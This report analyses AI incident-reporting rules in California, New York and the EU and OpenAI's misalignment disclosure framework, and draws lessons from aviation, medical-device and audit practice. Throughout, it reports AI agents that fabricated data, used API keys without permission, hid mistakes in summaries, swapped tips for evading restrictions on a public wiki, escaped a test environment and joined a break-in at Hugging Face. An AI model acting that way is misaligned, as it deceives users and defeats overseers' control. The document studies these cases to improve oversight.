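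Besides incident reports, SB 53 requires large frontier developers to send the office summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models, every three months or on another reasonable schedule that they choose. It also bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless the speaker acted reasonably and in good faith. The ban therefore penalizes some false insider claims that would otherwise have no consequences, but it usually would not cover false statements about smaller failures.

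The penalty is low, at no more than $1 million per violation, or 0.01 per cent of annual sales for a company that sells $10 billion a year. Only the attorney general can sue for it. Every frontier developer must report incidents, but the penalty clause applies only to those with revenue above the law's $500 million threshold.

### New York's shorter clock

New York legislators amended the RAISE Act to match California's law more closely. An earlier version tied its definition of safety incidents to the death or serious injury of at least 100 people or $1 billion in damage, according to Sidhu and colleagues. The final version adopts California's definition of a critical safety incident and uses the same thresholds for computing power and revenue, as *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* explains.

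The RAISE Act's deadline differs from SB 53's. Future of Privacy Forum's *The RAISE Act vs. SB 53* reports that the RAISE Act will give developers 72 hours from forming a reasonable belief that an incident occurred. A company can form that belief weeks before it finishes investigating, so this wording leaves less room for delay than SB 53's "discovering". Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) adds that a developer can file an amended report if it learns more later, so companies don't need a full explanation before they report.

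The state attorney general will enforce the Act, and private citizens cannot sue under it. When Governor Kathy Hochul signed the original bill in December 2025, her office announced penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The effect of faster reporting depends on how many events meet the definition, and by that measure New York will learn of no more failures than California.

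### Europe's two reporting rules

Article 73 of the AI Act covers high-risk AI systems, such as those that screen job applicants or control critical infrastructure. Its definition of a serious incident is broader than California's in several ways. It includes a single death or case of serious harm to a person's health, serious harm to property or the environment, a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, and a breach of obligations that protect fundamental rights, whether the AI system caused these directly or indirectly. The harm must have already happened, and Sidhu and colleagues note that the definition leaves out near misses, whereas SB 53's deception clause can include them.

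Under Article 73, the provider of a high-risk system must report an incident to the market surveillance authority of the country where it occurred. The usual limit is 15 days, with 10 for a death and two for critical infrastructure. According to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026), an amendment has postponed the duties for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 and, for some, 2 August 2028, so in practice Article 73 will not apply until then. Even then it will seldom apply to a laboratory test of a general-purpose model, because a model under test is not usually a high-risk system on the market.

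The Act has separate rules for the most capable general-purpose models. Their providers must report serious incidents to the AI Office, part of the European Commission, "without undue delay". The general-purpose AI code of practice sets specific deadlines. Its safety chapter has applied since August 2025, and the deadlines run from when a provider becomes aware of an incident, according to The Next Web. A signatory has five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach, including a cyberattack, and 15 days to report serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment. The reports go to the AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities, and the code does not require anyone to publish them.

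Companies sign the code voluntarily to show that they comply with the Act. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft have signed all of it. xAI signed only the safety chapter, and Meta refused to sign. Meta must still report serious incidents under the Act, but without the code's fixed deadlines.

European fines are much larger than American ones. A company with a worldwide turnover of €10 billion could pay up to €300 million. The Commission gained the power to impose these fines on model providers only on 2 August 2026, after most of that summer's incidents. No report under these rules is publicly known, and the same is true in California.

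Under both American and European law, the company is the first to decide whether an event is reportable. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* describes a process in which staff triage possible incidents flagged by automated monitoring, employees, users, regulators or the press. They then investigate, contain the problem, and analyse whether the law requires a report. A regulator that receives no report cannot tell whether the company analysed an event and ruled it out or never noticed it. SB 53 puts some pressure on this process, because a large developer can be fined for breaking its own published framework, just as it can for missing a report.

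### OpenAI's voluntary framework

OpenAI published *Our framework for reporting model misalignment* on 16 September 2026, eleven days after it acknowledged the wiki episode. The framework can apply to misalignment that hurt nobody, a kind of failure that the law mostly doesn't cover.

Any OpenAI employee may flag a possible case. Safety and alignment staff then assess what happened, what they still don't know, whether it affected anyone outside the company, and whether to publish. Gulf News' *OpenAI unveils system to track and disclose AI misalignment incidents* describes three tracks:

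- Cases that need little further investigation are ready for disclosure, and OpenAI aims to publish them within six business days.
- Cases that need a minor investigation have a target of 12 business days, or about two and a half weeks.
- Complex cases go to a larger investigation, the "slow track", which may include notifying third parties and a broader safety review. It has no fixed timetable.

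The track with no deadline covers the failures that outsiders most need to hear about. OpenAI can reasonably decline to promise a full account of a complicated break-in within 12 days, but it could have set a deadline for a short notice that something happened. The Office of Emergency Services asks for little more than such a notice.

The six reports that OpenAI published with the framework show what it considers worth disclosing. ITPro's *OpenAI reveals six more rogue AI incidents* describes them:

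- An unreleased model altered the summaries it used to continue long tasks, adding instructions to disregard its normal constraints. OpenAI found 27 such summaries.
- During training, GPT-5.6 Sol altered its summaries to hide mistakes or misbehaviour from users.
- A model looking for earnings figures used exposed API keys, which work like passwords, without permission. When it still could not get the figures, it invented them and presented them as data from the requested source.
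- A model that had worked out an answer about the size of lakes uploaded a file to the internet so that it could cite the file as its source, and did not tell the user.
- Models used a software repository as a message board.
- Agents shared files through a public hosting site although their instructions restricted them to local files.

Financial Express' *Self-generated prompts & deception* reports that OpenAI discovered the altered constraints on 9 August, the hidden mistakes on 9 July, and the lake and API key cases on 25 May. OpenAI therefore published them 38, 69 and 114 days after discovery. The lake case appears to be one that The Indian Express' *OpenAI discloses new AI misalignment incidents* dates to October 2025. If so, it also went undetected for about seven months. These gaps show how far OpenAI's earlier practice fell short of the targets it has since set. According to ITPro,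 OpenAI admitted that its disclosures had been "ad hoc and less frequent than ideal".

OpenAI says it will now publish cases even before it has fixed the behaviour. The Korea Times' *OpenAI plans regular reports on unexpected AI behavior* (2026) notes the company's warning that the reports describe individual instances and are not evidence of how often misalignment occurs. The warning is fair, but readers still cannot tell whether six published cases are six out of seven or six out of 700, and OpenAI's staff alone decide which ones qualify. An employee can flag a case but cannot make the company publish it, and no regulator can fine OpenAI for missing its own target.

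OpenAI said that no industry-wide framework existed at the time. It hoped its own would be a first step towards industry standards, and planned to develop more objective criteria with other developers, outside researchers, standards bodies and regulators. The Indian Express reports that Anthropic, Meta and the Chinese company Moonshot AI had also disclosed similar incidents months after they happened. Apart from the EU code, then, the large developers' common practice in September was to publish their own accounts when they were ready.

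### The Hugging Face break-in under each rule

OpenAI traced the July attack on Hugging Face to its own models on 20 July and told the public the next day. It probably did not have to report the attack under SB 53. Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at the Office of Emergency Services, said at a legislative hearing on 10 August that the hack "did not meet the threshold", according to Mission Local. If the law did apply and the reporting period began on 20 July, OpenAI had to report by 4 August.

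The definition may explain why. Nobody was injured, which rules out the weight-theft and loss-of-control clauses. The attack was a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, which can qualify as a catastrophic risk, but the known damage was far below $1 billion. The remaining clause, on deception, is harder to rule out. OpenAI wrote in August that its models had "communicated through unauthorized channels" and exploited weaknesses in shared infrastructure, and The Korea Times reports that they tried to hide their actions. The tests were designed to measure hacking, so the exception for tests of deception arguably doesn't apply.

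The case would then depend on whether the agents' behaviour showed a materially greater catastrophic risk. Officials could disagree about this. The agents were trying to get the answers to a test and did limited damage, but around 700 of them joined an attack that their developer had not noticed, and the same abilities might do far more harm if used on a hospital or a bank. Snow also spoke 16 days before OpenAI published its technical report, so if he relied on public information, he had not yet read about the message boards or the earlier alarms. The answer under SB 53 is therefore "probably not", but it is less certain than his remark suggests.

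The RAISE Act was not in force. Its definition would have raised the same doubt, and its deadline would have been 23 July. Article 73 did not apply, both because of the postponement and because the test did not involve a high-risk system.

The strongest argument that OpenAI had a duty to report comes from the EU code, which it had signed. A break-in at another company looks like a serious cybersecurity breach, and the five-day deadline, counted from 20 July, would have fallen on 25 July. OpenAI's public statement of 21 July would not have counted as a report to the AI Office. But OpenAI could argue that the Act exempts research and testing before a model reaches the market, since by its account an internal research model drove most of the attack. KQED reports that GPT-5.6 Sol also took part, which would weaken that argument if the model was already on the European market. Fortune (2026) says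 only that the Act may require disclosure. OpenAI may have sent the AI Office a report in July, but outsiders would not know because such reports are confidential.

OpenAI says its own framework would have put the incident on the large-investigation track, which has no deadline. It announced the incident on 21 July, sooner than any of these rules would have required.

California's lawsuit of 16 November against OpenAI alleges a public nuisance and a breach of the Unfair Competition Law, according to CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*. The claims do not rely on a missed report. The attorney general, Rob Bonta, called the Hugging Face attack "only one of 80 known incidents", many more than OpenAI had published in its six reports. OpenAI replied that the lawsuit singled it out over a problem that every major AI lab had identified.

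### The wiki episode under each rule

The agents that filled a German wiki with messages injured nobody and did little damage, so only SB 53's deception clause could apply. The agents swapped tips for getting round OpenAI's restrictions, which looks like an attempt to subvert controls. But they posted on a public website under names such as "OpenAIResearcher", so it is doubtful that they were deceiving anyone. It would be harder still to show that swapping answers to research tasks materially increased the risk of a catastrophe. If the episode did qualify, the reporting deadline would depend on the date of discovery. The deadline would have been 6 July if discovery is counted from 21 June, when people on OpenAI's network first visited the site, provided those visitors understood what they had found.

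The answer would have been the same under the RAISE Act, had it been in force, but with a shorter deadline. Article 73 would not apply. The EU code also fits the episode poorly, as The Next Web noted, because the agents caused neither a security breach nor serious harm. The moderator's lost hours were arguably harm to property, but hardly serious harm.

OpenAI's own framework would cover the episode if the company chose to apply it that way. OpenAI had considered the wiki similar to cases it had already shared, according to Engadget's *OpenAI responds after report exposed another incident*, so it might have judged the case ready for disclosure. If an employee had flagged it on Sunday 21 June, the six-day target would have fallen on 29 June and the 12-day target in the second week of July. The public learned of it from outside researchers on 4 September. However, OpenAI might have put the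 case on the slow track, which has no target date, because the wiki belonged to somebody else.

| Rule | Hugging Face break-in | Wiki episode |
|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | Probably not reportable, according to a state official; uncertain under the deception clause; otherwise due 4 August | Very probably not reportable; otherwise due as early as 6 July |
| RAISE Act | Not in force; would have been due 23 July if it qualified | Not in force; very probably not reportable |
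| Article 73 | Not reportable | Not reportable |
| EU code | Probably reportable by 25 July; uncertain because of the exemption for research and testing | Probably not reportable |
| OpenAI's framework | Large investigation, no deadline | Probably disclosable; track and date uncertain |

Tyler Johnston, founder of the AI watchdog the Midas Project, told Fortune that the American transparency laws passed so far "wouldn't actually cover these events". He is very probably right about the wiki event, and his claim matches the state's own view of the Hugging Face event. Johnston wants legislators to expand the laws so that the public hears about the next incident, whichever company causes it.

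OpenAI has also asked for changes to SB 53. In a post quoted in Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*, it proposed requiring developers to monitor models in training or evaluation for conduct that could bypass a third party's security controls and compromise its confidential information. That wording would cover the attack on Hugging Face but not the wiki, which anyone could edit and which held no secrets. As quoted, the proposal would require companies to monitor their models but not to report what they find.

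The FRONTIER Act, a bill in Congress, would go further by requiring developers to report a loss of control to the federal government within 72 hours, even if no one was hurt and the risk was not catastrophic. An escape from a test environment, like the one before the attack on Hugging Face, would probably count as a loss of control, and the wiki agents' behavior might too. But test environments leak often, so the rule could send officials many reports of harmless escapes.

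## How can a reporting system be designed so that its reports are believed?

An incident report is itself an insider claim, because the developer that files it usually holds the logs, chooses the wording and decides whether the event is worth reporting. A law that requires more reports gives officials more of these claims to judge, and how far officials can believe them depends on the rules companies must follow in writing them.

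*Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2026) compares reporting systems in nine American industries, including aviation, nuclear power and pesticides. It reduces the design of a reporting system to seven choices. The table compares two long-established systems and California's SB 53 on these choices.

| Choice | Aviation Safety Reporting System | Medical-device reports | SB 53 |
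|---|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Learning | Mostly accountability | Mostly accountability |
| Who reports to whom | Pilots, air traffic controllers, cabin crew and mechanics to NASA | Manufacturers and hospitals to the regulator | Developers to the Office of Emergency Services; the public may also report |
| Type of incident | Safety | Safety | Safety and security |
| Closeness to harm | Hazards and near misses | Deaths, serious injuries, and malfunctions that could cause them | Mostly actual harm |
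| Compulsory | No | Yes | Yes, for developers |
| Reporter's identity | NASA removes it | Public database names the manufacturer | Officials know it; the public does not |
| What follows | Public database and safety warnings | Public database, recalls, inspections | Anonymised yearly summary |

A reporting system's purpose limits its other design choices. A system meant for learning needs people to describe their own mistakes in detail, but they may be punished for those descriptions if the system is also meant to hold them accountable. Wei and Heim found that few systems manage both, and suggest that governments may need several systems with one purpose each. American aviation has separate systems. Airlines must report accidents to the authorities, and their crews can report to NASA in confidence.

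### Why pilots confide in NASA

On 1 December 1974 an airliner flew into a ridge near Washington, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier a crew from another airline had misread the same approach instructions and narrowly missed the same ridge. That airline had warned its own pilots but not other airlines. In 1975 the Federal Aviation Administration, which regulates American aviation, set up a confidential reporting system so that such warnings would spread. Pilots did not want to admit mistakes to the agency that could suspend their licences, so NASA, which has no power over them, took over the system the next year.

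A pilot who has made a mistake can send NASA a form. Analysts read it, sometimes phone the pilot with questions, and then remove the name and other identifying details. They return a dated slip as proof of filing. If the FAA learns of the violation some other way, the pilot can show the slip and avoid a fine or suspension. This protection applies only if the pilot filed within ten days and did not break the rule on purpose, and it excludes crimes and accidents. NASA publishes the anonymised reports in a searchable database and warns the industry about urgent hazards.

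The system had received more than two million reports by 2023, an average of about 40,000 a year. The reports are credible partly because a pilot gains little by inventing an error, and partly because many crews report independently. If ten crews who have never met report that the same runway sign is confusing, they are probably right.

Nobody knows how many events pilots don't report, so two million reports can't be used to calculate an accident rate. NASA tried to measure rates in a separate telephone survey of about 24,000 pilots in the early 2000s. In 2007 the Associated Press reported, citing someone familiar with the results, that bird strikes and near-collisions were at least twice as common in the survey as in other government monitoring. NASA had refused to release the results because they might damage public confidence in the airlines, and it published a redacted version only after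 an outcry.

Such a system needs more than a trusted recipient to work. The Federal Railroad Administration copied the aviation system, again with NASA receiving the reports, but only 23 of about 800 railway companies joined, according to Wei and Heim. Some left because they thought it was ineffective.

Wei and Heim doubt that the aviation model would suit AI developers. Competitors guard the technical details others would need to learn from a failure. Labour unions help run some of the FAA's other voluntary programmes, but they barely exist in the AI industry. NASA's promise also protects individuals from one regulator, whereas an AI developer fears courts, customers and investors as well.

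Pilots also share the danger with their passengers. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), commissioned by the state's governor, concludes that reporting works best for risks that reporters and regulators both want to reduce. AI developers want to avoid a catastrophe, but they have less to lose when an agent damages somebody else's website.

### What a legal duty adds

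Makers of medical devices must tell the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) when a device may have contributed to a death or serious injury, or has malfunctioned in a way that could do so if it happened again. They normally have 30 days to report, or five working days if the danger needs urgent action. Hospitals must report too, so a manufacturer that conceals a death risks being contradicted by the hospital where it happened. According to an analysis that Wei and Heim cite, manufacturers acting under this duty submitted about 90 per cent of the reports in the FDA's central database. Without the duty, the agency would probably hear about far fewer failures.

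Even so, many failures have gone unreported. The General Accounting Office, Congress's auditor, found in 1986 that less than 1 per cent of device problems in hospitals reached the FDA. Manufacturers had a duty to report at the time, but hospitals did not until 1990, when Congress extended the duty to them, so the 1986 figure is weak evidence of compliance today. Bommasani and colleagues cite evidence of low compliance with another compulsory scheme, for adverse reactions to vaccines.

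Companies also use gaps in the wording of reporting rules. Some American states once exempted encrypted data from their breach-reporting rules, and companies did not report thefts in which the hackers had also taken the encryption key. In states that closed this loophole, consumer complaints about breaches fell by 13.1 per cent, according to a 2023 study that Wei and Heim cite. SB 53 has a similar gap, since a developer need not report the theft of its model's weights unless somebody is hurt.

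Vague reporting rules cause similar trouble. When American rules on car defects were unclear about which documents carmakers had to hand over, some carmakers gave confusing answers or denied that faults concerned safety. One later recalled its cars for faults it had said did not concern safety.

Medical device reporting is only a partial model for AI. Customers of a released AI model can notice a failure and complain, much as hospitals do with faulty devices. A model used only inside the company that developed it has no outside customers, so the developer may be the only party that knows about a failure.

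### Near misses

One hospital study found that less than 1 per cent of reported safety incidents caused major harm and 82 per cent caused none. Another estimate that Wei and Heim cite puts near misses at up to 300 times the number of harmful events. A system that collects only reports of harm therefore misses most of the available evidence, and its operators learn about each weakness late.

American officials have begun to collect more information about AI incidents. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) describes voluntary guidance that three federal agencies published in October 2026 on incidents during the training and testing of AI agents. The guidance defines a control incident as one in which an agent takes significant uninstructed actions that compromise its operator's limits or oversight, whether or not anyone outside is affected. A control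 near miss is an event that stopped short of this but created a foreseeable or imminent risk of it. The agencies invite developers to report both.

In May and August, an Anthropic model filed 20 incomplete visa applications on a State Department website. It was supposed to fill in a practice copy of the form, but used the real one when the copy failed to load. The department processed none of the applications. SB 53 would almost certainly not cover such an event, although the same behavior on a hospital's or bank's website could do serious damage.

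The objection to near-miss reporting is that it would produce too many reports. If AI had 300 near misses for every harmful event, an office that received 20 harm reports a year could expect about 6,000 near-miss reports as well. Bommasani and colleagues recommend starting with a narrow list of harms and widening it later, because broad criteria in other fields have buried important reports. GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, written after the summer's break-ins, calls for compulsory reporting of near misses and of incidents during training, testing and internal use.

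The events at OpenAI are a reason for wider coverage, since staff saw agents using an unauthorised message board weeks before the attack on Hugging Face. A short compulsory notice for events of that kind, with a voluntary channel for fuller reports on the rest, would limit the volume of reporting. Companies would still have to judge which near misses were serious, and officials would need to inspect a sample of the events that companies left out.

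### Who may report

Most reporting systems rely on the party that caused the problem, which often has the best information and the strongest reason to withhold it. Reports from other people can fill the gaps. Sidhu and colleagues cite a study of generative AI cloud services in which people, rather than automated monitors, reported 38.3 per cent of incidents. American pesticide reporting draws on farm workers, doctors, poison control centres and laboratories, among others, because no single group sees all the harm.

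The moderator who deleted agents' messages from the German wiki might have reported them months earlier if somebody had been collecting such reports. California accepts such reports but is not required to review them. Dixon and Frase (2024), in *An Argument for Hybrid AI Incident Reporting*, and Bommasani and colleagues favour combining compulsory reports from companies with voluntary ones from others. The drawback is that officials must sort evidence of danger from complaints about poor products, and some accusations will be mistaken or malicious.

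Outside reporters matter even more for models that anyone can download and run, because the developer can't see what these models do on other people's computers and so may have nothing to report. *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models* (Matias and Zhang, 2026) cites University of Toronto researchers who showed in June that such models could power a computer worm that changes its strategy as it spreads.

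An organisation also reports more carefully when another will report the same event. In October 2026 the testing firm Trajectory Labs gave AI agents an impossible task, and they began probing the live website of Epoch AI, a research organisation, for answers that did not exist. Neely (2026), in *Incident reports as the practical AI regulator*, writes that both organisations published accounts on the same day, though no regulator required it, and attributes this to each knowing that the other would publish. Neely concedes that two reports are thin evidence, and both organisations had reputational reasons for openness. But readers could compare the two accounts, which they can't do when a company reports an event that nobody else saw.

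### Who investigates, and who is safe from punishment

Anthropic's and OpenAI's first explanations of their own incidents both needed correction, so a believable system needs someone outside the company to establish the cause. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigates American transport accidents but cannot make rules or impose fines. It lets the companies involved take part, so it gains their expertise and they get access to the findings. *Beyond Training* (2026) argues that without this separation of companies, regulators and investigators, companies tend to suppress reports or regulators tend to politicise them. Regulators have their own motives, since a large number of incidents may suggest that they have been doing a bad job.

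GovAI wants independent investigations of sufficiently serious AI incidents and near misses, and rules specifying the data that developers must preserve. Without the logs, investigators would have to rely on the company's account. GovAI also asks for better ways to attribute an agent's actions to its operator, because without them, victims like the wiki's host cannot tell whom to contact. The main cost is staff. Bommasani and colleagues report that the US cybersecurity agency expects to spend billions of dollars over ten years on handling compulsory cyber-incident reports, although they think the benefits would far exceed that.

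Fear of punishment reduces what people report. In one survey, 72 per cent of doctors said they would be more likely to report incidents if courts could not obtain the reports. *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) proposes a reporting scheme for developers. A summary of the same name by the think tank IAPS lists protection from liability for those who take part, legal sanctions for negligent or deliberate misreporting, and independent auditors to help detect it. The sanctions matter because protection alone would reward a company for filing a misleading report.

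A law can require people to report incidents and still protect those who do. European aviation law combines mandatory and voluntary reporting, removes identities from the reports, and does not punish honest mistakes. *Beyond Predictable Paths* (2026) recommends a similar approach for the EU's AI Act.

Protecting AI developers that report incidents could leave their victims without evidence. A narrower rule would keep the report itself out of court but allow victims to demand the underlying logs. It could also copy NASA's exclusion of deliberate violations. A developer that reported an agent's escape from a faulty test environment would then be safe from punishment, unless it had known of the fault and kept the test running.

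### Why counts mislead

A company that looks harder for incidents finds more of them. In an invented example, two firms each check a random sample of the tasks, or runs, their agents carried out in a year.

| | Firm A | Firm B |
|---|---|---|
| Runs in the year | 10 million | 1 million |
| Runs examined | 2 million | 20,000 |
| Incidents found | 40 | 2 |
| Incidents per million runs examined | 20 | 100 |
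| Estimated incidents in all runs | 200 | 100 |

Firm A probably caused about twice as many incidents in total, but its agents seem to misbehave only a fifth as often. A newspaper with only the reported counts would call Firm A twenty times worse. If Firm A doubles its checks next year and its agents behave exactly as before, it will report about 80 incidents, and its record will look worse.

Even a difference in rates can be due to chance. If Firm B's agents were no worse than Firm A's, Firm B would still find two or more incidents in 20,000 runs about 6 per cent of the time. The calculation also assumes that both firms define incidents the same way, detect them equally well and have runs of similar length. If one firm's runs last a minute and the other's last a week, incidents per hour of agent work would be a fairer measure.

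A count of reports needs to be published with the number of runs or hours the company examined, as well as the total it operated. The UK AI Security Institute gave the number examined when it reported problems in 10 of 122 runs, but most public records leave it out. *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) notes that there is no agreed way to analyse AI incident data or compare it over time.

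### Public databases and the press

Public databases of AI incidents mostly collect what journalists have already covered, so their totals reflect press attention as well as danger.

Self-driving cars allow a rare test of such a database, because California requires companies that test them on public roads to report every collision within ten days and the miles driven each year. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (Abraham, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compared these records with the press-based AI Incident Database for January 2019 to February 2025. The database listed up to four incidents a month, and none in more than half of the months. The state received at least one collision report every month, and as many as 22.

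The two monthly series were only weakly correlated, at 0.12 on a scale where 1 is a perfect correlation. Abraham and colleagues also used each source to classify every month by how the risk was developing, for example as rapidly expanding or under control. The two classifications matched in 15.3 per cent of months, compared with 9.7 per cent expected by chance.

Some of the mismatch is unsurprising, because the state's forms include minor bumps that no newspaper would cover and the database includes some accidents outside the state. But anyone relying on the database would have missed most changes in the state's figures. The number of press-reported incidents stayed flat while the number per million miles appeared to fall, though that decline was small enough to be due to chance.

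Agents inside AI companies are even harder to count from outside. No law requires developers to publish how many times they run their agents, and a misbehaving agent may leave no evidence for a journalist to find. Wei and Heim add that incident databases lack much of the information needed to learn from failures, and that industry contributes little to them.

### What companies tell investors

American securities law gives companies a separate reason to be candid. Companies registered with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) must describe in their filings the risks a reasonable investor would consider important, and may be liable for misleading statements. *Whose Risks Count?* (Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues, 2026) tested how well these filings cover actual AI harms.

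One study collected 9,001 incidents from three public databases and 18,229 filings from 328 companies. It used two AI models, with human checks on samples, to sort each incident and each relevant passage in the filings into one of 24 types of risk. It then checked whether the company had mentioned that type of risk before the incident and whether it did so in its next filing. This comparison was possible for 1,901 incidents.

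Companies reported only 33 of the 1,901 incidents in their filings, or 1.7 per cent. For 950 incidents, half of the total, the company mentioned the type of risk neither before nor after the incident. For 845 it mentioned the risk both before and after, and for 99 only after. The filings covered 67 per cent of system failures, such as errors and security weaknesses, but only 2 per cent of wider social harms, such as disinformation. Allmendinger and colleagues suggest that companies include harms in their filings mainly when somebody can make them pay for those harms.

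Even the covered half overstates how much companies disclosed, because a general warning that AI may make mistakes counted as disclosure of a later mistake. The share of incidents with no matching disclosure fell from 68 per cent in 2022 to 26 per cent in the first half of 2026, but companies may just have added more standard warnings. Allmendinger and colleagues cite an earlier case from cybersecurity. After the SEC issued guidance in 2011, companies began to disclose cyber risks whether or not they were especially exposed, and the disclosures became worse at predicting breaches.

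The study relies on the databases, which depend on press coverage. It also leaves out private companies, including OpenAI, which the databases link to more incidents than any company in the study except Alphabet, Google's parent. In October 2026 Anthropic filed with the SEC to sell shares to the public, so a similar comparison could include its filings. But the law requires companies to tell investors about risks to their money, and a break-in at a small organisation may not count as one.

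### Publicity and candour

A useful incident report sets out what failed, when staff noticed and which safeguards fell short. Hoefer points out that a plaintiff or prosecutor would want the same facts. Companies that expect their reports to be published may therefore write vaguely or avoid creating the evidence. Wei and Heim cite research suggesting that firms afraid of lawsuits may deliberately keep fewer records. That would undermine a confidential reporting system as well as a public one.

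When reports are secret, the public has to trust whoever receives them as well as the company. For years the FDA let some device makers send certain reports to a file that the public could not see. In 2016 its public database showed 84 injuries and malfunctions involving surgical staplers, while the hidden file held nearly 10,000, so surgeons who checked the public database would have been badly misled. The agency ended the practice and released the records after Kaiser Health News exposed it in 2019.

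Publicity can also make companies safer. Injuries at American mines fell after operators had to disclose their safety records in financial filings, according to research that Allmendinger and colleagues cite. AI developers are less likely to feel public pressure if only officials see their failures. GovAI reports that OpenAI notified EU authorities of the Hugging Face break-in, but the EU's rules do not require developers to share the lessons routinely with the rest of the industry.

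Confidential exchanges of safety information between companies may well prevent accidents, but they give customers and voters no new reason to believe a company. Infosecurity Magazine's *NVIDIA Group Proposes SAFE Initiative for Agentic Threat Intel Sharing* describes a plan, published in August by an alliance of more than 120 technology organisations, for confidential reports of AI security incidents and near misses. The draft calls for governance that no single company controls and prompt notice to affected organisations. Kolt and colleagues propose sharing information about risks only with developers that contribute some themselves, which discourages free-riding.

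Removing names before publication works for NASA because thousands of crews file reports, but only a handful of companies train frontier models. A summary that mentioned an agent's break-in at a platform for sharing AI models would identify OpenAI. If only two developers file reports, even a published total lets each subtract its own and learn the other's. *Beyond Predictable Paths* suggests categories broad enough for each to contain a sufficient number of reports. With five reports a year, those categories would be so broad that readers would learn almost nothing. Pooling reports across countries and including the many businesses that use AI agents would make anonymity more practical.

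Delay suits security secrets better, because a weakness is safer to describe after the company has fixed it. Security researchers often give a software maker 90 days before they publish a flaw. That limit would have been too long in the German wiki case. People on OpenAI's network first visited the site on 21 June, so 90 days from then would have ended on 19 September, 15 days after outside researchers published their findings.

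Any such limit also needs a clear starting point. An Anthropic model sent a false homicide tip to the Philadelphia police in July. The company detected this in late September and told the police in early October. The police complained of a delay of roughly two months, nearly all of which came before detection. A limit that runs only from detection gives companies more time if they check for incidents less often, so reports should also give the date of the event. The European Commission's reporting template has fields for start, end and detection dates, but Sidhu and colleagues note that it does not formally define them.

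Another compromise separates facts from blame. The NTSB publishes both its factual evidence and its conclusions about the cause, but American law bars the use of the board's own accident reports in lawsuits for damages. Under a similar law, an AI investigator could publish an account of an agent's actions within weeks and its analysis later, and plaintiffs could not use that analysis in court to prove fault.

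Officials could also publish a list of the reports they receive. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) includes such records among its criteria for judging reporting systems. An entry that gave only the company, the date and a broad category would not expose weaknesses in a model's safeguards. Anyone who had seen an incident from outside could check whether the company had reported it, and researchers could find omissions without reading confidential reports. But an entry would embarrass the company, which might then report less, so the list would work best alongside penalties for failing to report.

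## Can a confidential claim be checked without being published?

An official who receives a confidential report may be no better able to check it than a newspaper reader. Shareholders have long faced the same problem with company accounts. They rely on an auditor, who reads the firm's private books and publishes an opinion on them.

### How assurance works

Accountants also examine claims about things other than past financial results, under an international standard, IAASB's *ISAE 3000 (Revised)* (2013). It distinguishes three roles. The responsible party is responsible for the subject being examined and often makes the claim about it. The practitioner examines the claim, and the intended users are the people the practitioner expects to rely on the report. If OpenAI said that its monitors had covered 99 per cent of its agents' runs in October, OpenAI would be the responsible party, an outside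 examiner would be the practitioner, and regulators and customers would be the intended users.

According to the standard, the examiner's conclusion is "designed to enhance the degree of confidence of the intended users". Onora O'Neill criticises this aim when taken alone, because confidence in a false claim does harm. But the standard also requires the examiner to be sceptical and obtain sufficient evidence. An examiner who cannot get that evidence must qualify the conclusion or, if that would not be enough, either decline to give a conclusion or, where the law allows, withdraw.

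The standard offers two levels of assurance. For reasonable assurance, the examiner does enough work to make the risk of a wrong conclusion acceptably low and gives an opinion, such as that the 99 per cent figure is fairly stated. For limited assurance, the examiner does less work, accepts a higher risk, and reports only whether they found anything suggesting that the figure is materially wrong.

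The percentages here are invented, because the definitions give none for these risks. Suppose a regulator thinks there is a 30 per cent chance that OpenAI's figure is materially wrong, and that examiners never reject a correct figure. If an examiner giving reasonable assurance would miss the error 5 per cent of the time, a clean report cuts that chance to about 2 per cent. If an examiner giving limited assurance would miss it 40 per cent of the time, a clean report cuts the chance only to about 15 per cent.

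A limited-assurance conclusion can sound much like a company's own statement that it has found no evidence of harm, as OpenAI said of patient records after the Medicare breach. But the conclusion comes from someone outside the company, who must also describe the basis for it.

An examiner also needs criteria for judging the claim. OpenAI could supply them for the 99 per cent claim by defining a run and saying what counts as covering one. There are no agreed criteria for "Our model is safe", so an auditor could confirm many of the facts behind a safety claim and still be unable to give an opinion on the claim itself. Navaie (2026) argues in *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* that no finite set of tests can show that a general-purpose model is safe, because people can use it in an unlimited range of ways. Navaie's more modest goal is for independent reviewers to be able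 to reconstruct, contest and update a safety claim.

### What an auditor would need to see

*NeurIPS Should Require Reproducibility Standards for Frontier AI Safety Claims* (Vishwarupe, Flechais and colleagues, 2026) describes the evidence that different safety claims require and the parts that are usually missing. NeurIPS is a leading machine-learning conference. The claims in the table are the paper's examples.

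| Claim | What an examiner needs | What is usually missing |
|---|---|---|
| "Our model refuses 94% of harmful prompts" | The prompts, the judging method, the scoring rules and the exact model version | The prompts, the instructions to raters and the reason for the pass mark |
| "Training cut toxic output by 80%" | The training settings, the model that scored answers during training, the tests and the original model | The scoring model and the tests |
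| "Outside testers found no dangerous help with weapons" | The test protocol, the threshold for danger and the reason for it, and what the tests covered | The protocol and the reason for the threshold |
| "The model poses low risk to critical infrastructure" | The scope, the method, the raters' qualifications and the scoring criteria | A clear method and any independent access |

An examiner must also know which version of the model the company tested. Developers sometimes test a version with weakened refusals, to find out the worst it could do, and then sell a different version.

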